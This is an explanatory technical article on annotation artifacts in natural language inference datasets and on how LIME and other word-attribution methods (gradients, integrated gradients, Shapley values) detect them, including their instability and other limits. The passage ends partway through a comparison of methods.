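# Using LIME and other word highlights to find dataset artifacts in language understanding tasks, and why the datasets are hard to repair

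## Dataset artifacts and word highlights

A dataset artifact is an accidental link between the wording of an example and its label. Language models trained on labelled examples learn these links along with the intended skill, and a model that relies on them can score well on a test from the same source without doing the task. Researchers look for artifacts with tools that highlight the words behind a model's prediction. One such tool, LIME, deletes words at random and records how the prediction changes. Repairing the data has proved harder than finding artifacts, because fixing one link tends to leave others in place and sometimes creates new ones.

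### Natural language inference and its crowd-written datasets

Much of the research on artifacts concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Assuming the premise is true, the system must decide whether the hypothesis is also true (entailment), conflicts with the premise (contradiction), or could be either true or false (neutral). One premise in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a 2015 collection of more than half a million pairs, describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. This premise entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." It is neutral towards "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", since she may have other reasons to sell.

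The label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it, since the same sentence can follow from one premise and contradict another. In SNLI, however, the hypotheses contain clues to the label because of how they were collected. The dataset's builders showed crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, a photo caption as the premise and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. Every premise gets one hypothesis of each kind, so the premise alone does not help predict the label. But people who repeatedly have to invent false sentences about photos fall back on habits, and these habits differ between labels.

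Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well those habits predict the label. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and two-word sequences, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. On MultiNLI, a later corpus that applies the same procedure to several genres of text, it reached 53.9% on genres that also occur in the training data and 52.3% on genres that do not. Always guessing the most common label gives 34% to 35%. A model like this one, which receives only part of the input, is called a partial-input baseline, and its accuracy shows that the hypothesis alone contains clues to the label.

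To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training set:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when the word and the label occur together as often as chance predicts, and it grows as they occur together more often. Smoothing the raw counts by adding 100 kept rare words from topping the list by luck. The table shows words that help predict each label and the habits that probably produced them.

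| Label | Telling words | Probable habit of the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, outside, animal, instrument, (at) least, some, various | Replace a specific word with a general one (dog with animal, guitar with instrument) or an exact number with a vague one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, first, favorite, most, because | Add a detail, a superlative, a cause or a purpose that the premise does not mention |
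| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, naked, cat | Negate something; name a state that rules out any activity or any clothing; put a cat where the photo has a dog |

Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated the task with two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment mentioned "animals outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick". The workers' own sentences also used general nouns, outdoor settings and purpose clauses.

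A hypothesis's length is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Workers probably wrote many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Even the most telling words are not very frequent, so the 67% comes from many small clues added together. Removing "nobody" and "sleeping" is therefore unlikely to fix the data.

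### What counts as an artifact

A model should learn some correlations between words and labels, such as the one between "horrendous" and negative ratings in film reviews. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) use two distributions to distinguish these correlations from artifacts. D is the distribution that the training examples come from, including accidental patterns from how people collected and labelled them. D* is the ideal distribution of the task, which one could approximate by having well-trained experts label a careful sample of the texts that the model will be used on. Let f(x) be 1 if the input x has some feature and 0 otherwise. The feature f is a dataset artifact if f(x) correlates with the label y in D but not in D*. In SNLI, the word "nobody" is an artifact because its correlation with contradiction comes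 from the way crowd workers make up false captions. Sampling from D* usually costs too much, so deciding whether a correlation is an artifact depends partly on a judgement about what the task is.

A model trained on a dataset with an artifact may not use that artifact, so the claim that it has learned a shortcut (a decision rule based on an artifact) needs separate evidence. Gururangan and colleagues looked for such evidence by splitting the test sets according to whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled each example correctly. The best of the three full NLI models they tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The gap suggests that the full model used the same clues as the classifier, though the second group may also contain harder inferences.

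ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool an existing model, provides contrary evidence. In *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained one model on full sentence pairs and another on hypotheses alone. On ANLI's third round, the two had similar accuracy, 49.8% and 48.1%. But both were right on only about 27% of the test set, hardly more than the 24% expected by chance if their correct answers were unrelated. The hypotheses contained usable clues, but the full model apparently made little use of them.

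A model that has a shortcut does not depend on it for every prediction. Suppose a model correctly labels the hypothesis "Nobody is on the dock" as a contradiction of the bamboo-seller premise. It may have compared the two sentences or relied on the word "nobody", and we can't tell which from its overall accuracy. Word highlights address this question for a single input.

Another distinction is between word-level and pattern-level artifacts, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues call "granular" and "abstract". A word-level artifact is a single word or token that predicts the label, as "nobody" predicts contradiction. A pattern-level artifact is a relation or structure, such as the word overlap between premise and hypothesis in MultiNLI. Entailed hypotheses there tend to share most of their words with the premise, so high overlap predicts entailment regardless of which words are shared. A highlight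 can mark "nobody", but it has no single word to mark for overlap, which is a relation between the two sentences.

### Highlights, faithful and plausible

A highlight, or extractive explanation, scores or marks the parts of the input that account for a prediction. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, gives an example of an NLI pair in which the premise has a race dog running on a track and the hypothesis has it running around a yard. A highlight can only mark words already in the two sentences, such as "track" and "yard", while a free-text explanation can add the connecting fact that people do not usually have race tracks in their yards.

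The word highlights used to find artifacts mostly come from feature attribution methods, which score each input word by its importance to one prediction. These methods are post hoc, meaning they work on an already trained model without changing it. LIME is one example. Others use gradients to measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word's numerical representation.

A highlight is plausible if it looks to a person like a reasonable basis for the label, and faithful if it accurately reflects what the model relied on. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing a highlight with the words that human annotators marked. This comparison doesn't measure faithfulness, because the annotators marked what justifies the label for them, and the model may have used something else. Tests of faithfulness examine the model's prediction instead. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović,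 the usual standard is that the highlighted words should be enough for the prediction on their own, and the rest of the input should no longer imply it.

A plausible highlight can mislead someone looking for artifacts. If the highlight for "Nobody is on the dock" marks "Nobody", most readers will accept it, since that word does make the sentence false. But the same highlight would appear if the model had ignored the premise. An odd highlight is often more useful. If it marks "cat" and nothing in the premise, there is reason to count how often "cat" occurs with each label. This inference holds only if the highlight is faithful to the model, because otherwise the attribution method may have caused the oddity and the model may be sound.

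### How common label leakage is now

Researchers have known about hypothesis-only clues since 2018, but new datasets still contain them. Saxon and colleagues trained larger language models, mostly RoBERTa-large, on single sentences from ten NLI datasets. In the newer datasets, the single-sentence model beat the majority guess by at least 8 percentage points, and by 19 on average. The table shows some of their results.

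| Dataset | Where the examples come from | Sentence the model received | Accuracy (%) | Points above majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers, from photo captions | Hypothesis | 71.6 | 37.8 |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers, several genres | Hypothesis | about 60 | about 24 |
| XNLI | Human translations of MultiNLI examples into 14 languages | Hypothesis | 55.0 | 21.7 |
| ANLI | Writers who tried to fool a model | Hypothesis | 48.2 | 14.7 |
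| CAugNLI | Counterfactual edits of existing examples | Premise | 41.9 | 8.0 |
| "Debiased" SNLI | SNLI plus generated examples, built to avoid leakage | Hypothesis | 65.3 | 29.8 |

The SNLI figure is higher than the 67.0% that fastText reaches on the same data, so the amount of leakage a test finds depends on the classifier as well as the dataset, and a weak classifier gives only a lower bound. The XNLI result is the hardest to explain if artifacts are just lists of words. That model was trained only on English and tested only on other languages, yet most of the leakage remained. Part of what gives away the label must be what people choose to write about when they need a false or neutral sentence.

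Leakage also depends on whether annotators write the hypotheses, and on who those annotators are. SICK, an older dataset whose annotators labelled ready-made sentence pairs, showed little leakage in the study by Saxon and colleagues, with accuracy only 4 points above the majority guess. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, has one test set written by lay people and one by experts. The best hypothesis-only model reached about 60% on the lay set, where the three words most strongly associated with contradiction were all negations. In the expert data, only one of the top three was a negation.

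Dataset builders have since begun to replace crowd workers with language models, and unfiltered model output reveals more about the label than human writing does. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that the SNLI workers had received, with premises from SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT labelled between 86% and 96% of the models' hypotheses correctly, against 72% of the human ones. Ten well-chosen words were enough for more than 60% accuracy on each model's data, while ten words from SNLI did barely better than always guessing the most common label. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions, so the word appears in about a third of its contradictions. Correct labels do not prevent such artifacts, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels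 and 92.7% of SNLI's on a sample of 300 pairs. The models also copied from the example in their prompt, much as the crowd workers seem to have done, and "Someone" and "catch" became signs of a neutral hypothesis in Llama's data.

Those three models are now old, but a newer one also produced artifacts. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, had GPT-5.2 write an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and found in a pilot that frequent words were tied to particular labels. They then banned those words, simple negations in contradictions and hedges such as "might" in neutral sentences, and kept hypotheses for the same premise within four words of each other in length. They also discarded or regenerated examples that two automatic classifiers got right, and had native speakers check the rest. They tested two language models on the hypothesis alone, using F1, which combines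 precision and recall. The models scored between 21 and 29, below the chance level of about 33.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models answered from a prompt, with no training on the dataset, and so had no chance to learn which of its words go with which label. A cruder test did find signs of an artifact. A rule that labels the longest hypotheses entailment and the shortest neutral scored 51.02 before filtering, 39.02 on the main part of the finished dataset and 54.04 on the hard part. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the score on the hard part to an excess of entailment labels there.

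A more direct remedy is to keep the hypothesis fixed and change the premise until the label changes. A hypothesis-only model can then label at most one example in each pair correctly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the hypothesis-only model's score fell to 49.3% on such a set, compared with 41.7% for always guessing the most common label. Low scores still do not rule out artifacts, because some appear only when a model reads both sentences.

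The problem extends beyond NLI. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited 14 benchmarks with a classifier that used six surface features of the answer or hypothesis, including its length and the number of negations and hedges. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 means no leakage. SNLI scored 0.591 and MultiNLI 0.641. MedHallu, a medical benchmark whose incorrect answers were written by a language model, scored 0.821. HaluEval QA scored 0.973, largely because its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. BoolQ and PIQA, at 0.525 and 0.509, leaked almost nothing that these features could detect. ANLI also had one of the lower scores, but Saxon and colleagues had beaten the majority guess on it by 14.7 points with a stronger model,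 so a low AUC on these six features is weak evidence that a dataset is free of artifacts.

Which hypothesis a model is given can also be a clue to the label, apart from the wording. ContractNLI pairs every contract with the same 17 hypotheses. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) predicted the label from which of the 17 it was, without reading any contract. They got 65.9% right, compared with 46.3% for always guessing the most common label. They treat this as the same kind of artifact that hypothesis-only baselines expose in other NLI datasets. That is debatable under the definition with D and D*. If most real contracts do contain a certain clause, the correlation would also hold in an ideal sample, and the only mistake would be to take 65.9% as a sign that the model understood the contract.

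## How LIME scores the words of a text

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time and works with any classifier that returns probabilities. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). One of their examples was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the word was an artifact of the data.

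LIME deletes words from the text and fits a small linear model, called the surrogate model, to the classifier's outputs on the altered texts. The surrogate model's weights are the word scores.

### The steps of the algorithm

LIME first lists the d distinct words of the text. It can then describe any shortened version of the text with a vector z of d ones and zeros, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a word that is absent. Only the surrogate model uses these vectors. The classifier receives the shortened text itself and may turn it into any internal representation.

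LIME next deletes words at random, as *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes. It draws a number s between 1 and d, the number of distinct words in the text, with every number equally likely. It then picks s distinct words at random and removes every copy of each, so if "good" occurs ten times and is chosen, all ten disappear. On average, this removes about half of the text's distinct words.

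Removing all copies of a word together causes a problem in NLI, because the premise and the hypothesis often share words. If a user passes both sentences to LIME as one string, LIME removes "dock" from both at once, and the word's score can't show which copy the model relied on. According to LIME's documentation, users should turn this setting off only for classifiers that use word order. With the setting off, LIME scores each position separately and replaces each removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". Models such as BERT and RoBERTa use word order, and ferret, a toolkit for explaining such models, turns the setting off.

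LIME then runs the model on every shortened text and records f(z), the probability of the label that the user wants to explain. By default, it uses 5,000 texts for each explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in less than three seconds on a laptop, but their model was a random forest, which needs little compute. Explaining 1,000 NLI pairs takes five million queries, which requires a lot of compute with a large language model.

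Shortened texts that stay close to the original count for more in the fit. The weight of a text is

π(z) = exp( −D(z)² / 2ν² )

where D(z) is the cosine distance between z and the vector of ones, and ν is the bandwidth, which controls how fast the weight falls with distance. If s of the d words are missing, D(z) = 1 − √(1 − s/d). The distance therefore depends only on how many words are missing, and deleting "nobody" takes a text no further from the original than deleting "the". The original paper writes the kernel (the weighting function) without the factor 2, as exp(−D²/σ²). The software also multiplies distances by 100, so its default bandwidth of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25 in the formula. At this setting, a text that has lost a quarter of its words has a weight of 0.87, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters has 0.14.

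Finally, LIME fits the surrogate model

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

by choosing the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

over all the shortened texts, with at most K of the word weights different from zero. Ribeiro and colleagues state this as a special case of a more general objective, L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the weighted error above, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which here is infinite if the surrogate uses more than K words. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so their algorithm first selects K words with Lasso, a linear regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those words by least squares.

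The current software differs in some details. K is 10 by default. If the user asks for six words or fewer, the software adds words to the surrogate one at a time. Otherwise, it fits all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which slightly penalises large weights. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this penalty hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a text of a few dozen distinct words.

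A word with a positive score raises the probability of the label, and a word with a negative score lowers it. LIME explains each label separately, so in NLI a word has one score each for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

### A worked example with two words

Suppose a user wants to know why a model labels the hypothesis "Nobody is outside" a contradiction of its premise. To keep the arithmetic short, only "nobody" and "outside" vary, and all four combinations have equal weight. The model's outputs are invented.

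| Words present | Model's probability of contradiction | Surrogate's value | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.30 | +0.03 |
| "outside" | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| "nobody" | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.91 | +0.03 |

With equal weights, the score of a word is the model's average output when the word is present minus its average output when the word is absent. For "nobody" this is 0.92 − 0.29 = 0.63. For "outside" it is 0.595 − 0.615 = −0.02. The intercept w₀, the surrogate's value when both words are absent, is 0.30.

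The surrogate misses every value by 0.03. More samples would not reduce this error, because the table already contains every possible combination. The error arises because the effect of "outside" depends on whether "nobody" is present. Adding "outside" lowers the probability by 0.08 without "nobody" but raises it by 0.04 with it. A linear model has only one weight for "outside", so the fitted weight is the average of the two effects, −0.02. The effects differ by 0.12, and least squares spreads this difference over the four rows as an error of 0.03 in each.

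The software reports the quality of the fit as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. R² is 0.99 here, so the large score for "nobody" is a good summary of what the model does with these texts. The sign of the small score for "outside" is misleading, however. The score is negative, but deleting "outside" from the full text lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.90, so the word supports the prediction there.

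The software also returns the surrogate's prediction for the full text (0.91 in the example), which the user can compare with the model's own output (0.94). Ribeiro and colleagues recommended checking the fit because a model can be so non-linear around a text that no linear surrogate is faithful to the model there. But R² measures the fit only on the shortened texts, so it can't show whether the model behaves the same way on those texts as on normal ones.

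### What the theory guarantees

LIME was widely used for several years before Mardaoui and Garreau gave the first proofs that its scores for text are correct in simple cases. They analysed the default software, leaving out only the step that limits the explanation to K words.

Their main theorem is that the scores approach fixed values as the number of samples grows. These values depend on the model, the text and the bandwidth, but not on the random draws. When the bandwidth is large, they have a simple approximate form, in which a word's score is high if the model's average output over shortened texts that contain the word is well above the typical average for the other words in the text.

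The fixed values are also linear in the model. If a model's output is the sum of the outputs of two other models, each word's score is the sum of its scores for those two. This makes it easier to understand explanations of a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It also gives users of NLI models a check. The probabilities of the three labels always add up to 1, and a constant output gives every word a score of zero. A word's scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction should therefore add up to about zero when the surrogate uses all the words.

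For very simple models, LIME's scores reflect the words the model uses. If a model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and all the others a score of about 0, so a shortcut based only on "nobody" would be easy to see. Mardaoui and Garreau also tested a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words clearly positive scores and the rest scores near zero, and words that the tree checks earlier tended to score higher. Their formulas also imply that, with a wide bandwidth and a long text, LIME gives two words scores of about 0.5 each whether the model requires both words or either one.

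Another result concerns linear models whose inputs are TF-IDF values. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", and it is high for words that are frequent in a text but rare in the collection the text comes from. For a word that occurs m times in the text and in N₁ of the collection's N documents, the version in the analysis is

m · ( log[ (N + 1) / (N₁ + 1) ] + 1 )

divided by a constant that gives the text's whole vector a length of 1. In a collection of 9,999 documents, a word that occurs in all of them has a factor of 1 in the brackets, while a word that occurs in 99 of them has a factor of 5.6. Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME's score for a word is then approximately

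1.36 × the model's coefficient for the word × the word's TF-IDF value in the text

In 100 runs with default settings on a document with 29 distinct words, the scores matched this formula closely, even though the derivation assumes a very large bandwidth. Under the formula, two words with the same coefficient can have very different scores in the same text because one is rarer, so anyone looking for artifacts can't treat the ranking within a single highlight as a ranking of what the model learned from the data.

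These results cover models much simpler than the ones people now use for NLI. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) extends the analysis to a model with attention, which language models use to combine information from different words. The simple cases are still useful, because a method that failed on them would be hard to trust on larger models.

The convergence theorem is also of limited practical use. For a model that outputs probabilities, the number of samples that guarantees accurate scores grows as d⁹, where d is the number of distinct words, so doubling d multiplies it by 512. The number also contains the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth, so nobody can run that many queries. That many samples are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. In the experiments on documents with 29 and 35 distinct words, 5,000 samples gave scores close to the predicted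 ones. For longer texts, only testing can show whether 5,000 samples are enough.

### Bandwidth and repeated runs

The bandwidth can change the sign of a word's score, as the example with "nobody" and "outside" shows. With the default bandwidth instead of equal weights, the full text has a weight of 1, each text with one word missing has about 0.50, and the text with neither word has 0.0003, so the text with neither word has almost no effect on the fit. The score of "nobody" becomes 0.69 and the score of "outside" becomes +0.04. The model's four outputs are the same as before, but "outside" has changed from weak evidence against contradiction to weak evidence for it.

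Mardaoui and Garreau found the same effect in a real explanation. The score of the word "came" was negative when ν was about 0.1 and positive when it was above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The documentation of eli5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still describes the kernel width as hard to tune, particularly when there are many features.

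With a narrow bandwidth, LIME measures what the model does when a few words are missing, and with a wide one, when many are missing. Both measurements are valid, so if a word's score changes sign between them, no single number can express its effect. The scores of strong word-level shortcuts should depend less on the bandwidth, as with "nobody" in the example, but users have to check.

Random sampling is a separate cause of variation, because two runs on the same text delete different words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) measured this by running LIME 100 times on a newsgroup text and recording which three words it selected each time. The study also tested LIME on artificial data whose relevant features were known, and LIME did not always select the ones that mattered locally. In one region of the data, sampling ten times closer to the example recovered much of the correct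 answer, so repeated runs at the original setting could have agreed and still been wrong.

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured how much LIME's explanations depend on the number of samples. They explained the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on three collections of texts, varying only the number of samples, from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared the results with those from the default 5,000. On average, similarity to the default explanation was 16% to 28.5% below a perfect match, with the largest difference for IMDB film reviews. Longer texts were more affected, as the theory would suggest. For the film reviews, small changes in the number of samples made a clear difference below about 4,000 samples and less above that. Burger and colleagues also conclude that earlier work with only 500 samples greatly overstated LIME's instability.

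They do not establish what causes the variation. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) proposes a cause for images, where LIME deletes patches instead of words. Most samples lack about half of the patches, and with a small bandwidth their weights are almost zero, about 10⁻⁷⁰ for an image with 20 patches. The samples then have so little influence that the penalty in the ridge regression dominates the fit, and the scores shrink towards zero and vary between runs. In one example, two runs with 16,384 samples each shared less than 40% of the patches that either run selected.

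This explanation does not apply well to text at the default settings. Tan and colleagues use a distance that keeps growing with the number of deleted parts, whereas the cosine distance for text never exceeds 1. A text that has lost half of its words still has a substantial weight of 0.50. The variation that Burger and colleagues measured is therefore more likely to come from estimating many word scores with too few samples. If so, more samples should help, but they require more queries. Narrowing the bandwidth a lot, however, can cause the problem that Tan and colleagues describe.

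### Texts with half their words missing

LIME deletes words at random, which can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad" (an example from *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). People can still guess what this means, but a classifier trained on complete sentences was not trained on fragments like it. Its output may therefore depend on quirks that don't affect normal inputs, and LIME fits its surrogate model to these outputs along with the rest.

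The two-word example shows how this can distort a score. Suppose the model had given the text with neither word a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.33, and its other three outputs had stayed the same. With equal weights, the score of "nobody" would fall from 0.63 to 0.51, and that of "outside" from −0.02 to −0.14. A user might then suspect that the model treats "outside" as evidence against contradiction, even though the only output that changed was for a fragment that no real dataset contains.

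In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly such deletions affect BERT classifiers for film reviews (SST) and for e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations.

| | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on full texts (%) | 87.8 | 90.9 |
| Points lost with one word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Points lost with LIME's deletions | 16.4 | 25.7 |

Even a good model should show part of this loss. If the deletions remove "nobody", the remaining hypothesis may no longer contradict the premise, in which case the model is right to change its answer. We therefore can't tell from the figures how much of the loss comes from confusion over broken text, but they show that LIME collects most of its evidence where the model behaves very differently than on the original.

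Deleting words also shortens the text, which causes a further problem in NLI. If a model has learned that short hypotheses in SNLI tend to be entailed, deleting any word from a hypothesis may make the model more likely to predict entailment. LIME would then give many words a small negative score for entailment, and the highlight would not show that length was the cause.

Pham and colleagues tried to fix this by using BERT to replace each deleted word instead of leaving a gap. They tested the resulting scores in two ways. The first test removed the highest-scoring words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Accuracy should fall further when the scores are more faithful. The replacements made LIME slightly but consistently better on this test. The second test compared the highlights with phrases that people had marked in film reviews, and there the replacements lowered LIME's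 F1 slightly, from 0.568 to 0.557.

Replacement has its own weakness, which Pham and colleagues found in a related method that replaces one word at a time. If the language model predicts the missing word correctly, it puts the same word back, so the classifier's output doesn't change and the word scores near zero however much the classifier relies on it. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicted "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The score of "hot" stayed near zero even after the researchers randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer. On e-SNLI, BERT predicted the missing word correctly about 60% of the time. Replacement could therefore miss an artifact in a common phrase.

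Mihaila and colleagues used a larger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with stricter instructions. The model wrote 20 versions of each text, keeping some words and replacing the others. In half of the versions the replacements were meant to preserve the predicted label, and in the other half to push the prediction towards a different one. The researchers then measured how often the words that people had marked received higher scores than other words, where 0.5 is chance. LIME reached 0.510 for film reviews, 0.336 for hate speech and 0.255 for sentences with grammatical errors. The new method reached 0.681, 0.627 and 0.598.

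These gains are hard to interpret for finding artifacts because they are gains in plausibility, and a faithful highlight of a shortcut should disagree with the human annotators. The test also used only 150 short texts, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. The language model is given a target label, so it will tend to change the words that determine the label for a competent reader. This can give "bad" a high score in a film review and a meaningless clue such as "Posting" a low one. Pham and colleagues found no such gain in agreement when BERT filled the gaps without instructions about the label, so some of the improvement may come from the instructions rather than from the more natural text.

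### Variants and what they cost

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 50 modified versions of LIME and sorts the problems they address into five groups: perturbed examples that are too far from the original, a surrogate that fits the model poorly, scores that vary between runs, explanations that are hard to read, and explanations that take too long to compute. Solving one problem can make another worse. For example, stable scores usually require more queries and therefore more time. The table shows some variants that apply to text.

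| Variant | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | Estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs | More queries when the estimate is high |
| BayLIME | Uses Bayesian regression, optionally with prior beliefs about the scores | Priors can pull the scores towards what the user already expected |
| OptiLIME | Chooses the bandwidth automatically, balancing stability against fit | The most stable bandwidth may not give the best fit near the text |
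| GLIME | Draws samples near the original instead of weighting distant ones down | The user still has to decide what counts as near |
| AttentionLIME | Uses the model's attention weights to narrow the search | Requires access to the inside of the model |
| SS-LIME | Replaces words with similar ones instead of deleting them | A replacement may carry the same artifact, as "no one" would for "nobody" |
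| Anchors | Returns a rule, such as "not bad" predicting a positive review | Gives no score for each word, and a rule may apply to few texts |

BayLIME's prior beliefs make the scores more stable, but they may not help find artifacts nobody expected, which are the hardest to find. SS-LIME's similar words keep the text natural, but they may also keep the shortcut active, so that the prediction does not change and the word responsible gets a low score. S-LIME carries less risk of hiding artifacts because it keeps LIME's deletions and only adds samples, but those deletions still produce broken texts.

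Knab and colleagues list only two LIME variants made specifically for text, AttentionLIME and SS-LIME. Most of the others are for tables, images or time series, and nine are meant to work on text, tables and images. Code was missing for about half of the methods in the review, and many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME, so there is little evidence about which variant works best on text. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes the original as popular despite its instability, because it works with any model and runs faster than exact SHAP, another common attribution method.

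## Choosing a method and its settings

LIME needs only a model's output probabilities, but it needs thousands of them for each explanation. Other attribution methods can take much less computation if the user has access to the model's weights. Methods often highlight different words for the same prediction. To find out which methods to trust, researchers have planted shortcuts in training data, so that they knew which words a faithful highlight should mark. The best method differed between models, and with poor settings some popular methods missed even simple shortcuts.

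### Gradients and Shapley values

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 entries in the standard BERT model. The gradient ∇ᵢf of the model's output f for token i also has 768 entries. Each one measures how fast the output changes when the matching number in the embedding changes. A highlight needs a single score per token, and the simplest is the length of the gradient, or gradient norm:

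score(i) = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖ = √( Σⱼ (∂f/∂xᵢⱼ)² )

This is the L2 norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values instead. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every token, but the user needs access to the model's weights. Neither norm can be negative, so neither can show which label a word supports.

Gradient times input has the same cost and does give a sign. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding xᵢ, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

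score(i) = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

This estimates how much replacing the embedding with zeros would lower the output, assuming the output changes at a constant rate. The assumption fails when a model is very confident. Suppose a word raises the log-odds of a label from 0 to 8, which raises the label's probability from 0.50 to 0.9997. The probability curve is almost flat there, so the word's score is only about 0.003. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in generative language models.

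Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient at m points on a straight line between the input and a baseline b, which is meant to represent missing information:

score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf( b + (k/m)(x − b) ), for k = 1, …, m

In the example, with zeros as the baseline, the score is about 0.50, which is how much the probability actually rose. Integrated gradients also needs the weights, and it takes m times as much computation as a single gradient. The studies below used between 16 and 1,000 points.

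Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For text, they divide the model's output among the words. If v(S) is the output when only the words in the set S are present, the score of word i in a text of d words is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where S runs over all sets of words that do not include i. This is the average effect of adding the word when someone builds up the text one word at a time in random order. In the earlier example with "nobody" and "outside", adding "nobody" first raises the probability of contradiction by 0.57, and adding it second raises it by 0.69, so its score is 0.63. The score of "outside" is −0.02. With two words, these are the same scores that LIME gives with equal weights, but with more words the two methods usually differ. Shapley values always add up to the difference between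 the outputs for the full and the empty text, which is 0.61 here.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every set of words, which means over a million queries for a text of 20 words. SHAP is a family of approximations that use fewer queries. *Shapley Values* (2025) analyses two of them. PermutationSHAP samples random word orders, while KernelSHAP samples sets of words and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does. Neither needs access to the model's weights, but both still need many queries. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to score 100 adjectives, with 200 sampled sets for each of 285 questions, or 57,000 queries per model. Gradient SHAP, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes, uses less computation because it approximates Shapley values from gradients at points between a baseline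 and the input.

Each family has a basic weakness, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Gradients measure how the model responds to tiny changes in its input, which may not match the effect of removing a word. LIME and SHAP do remove words, but they have the same problem with broken texts described above.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can rank the same word very differently. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares explanations of one prediction by a BERT sentiment classifier, on a film review that contained the word "eastwood". The gradient norm ranked "eastwood" highest of all the tokens, integrated gradients put it in the middle, and gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest. A developer who suspected that the model had linked certain names to a label could not tell whether this example supported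 the suspicion.

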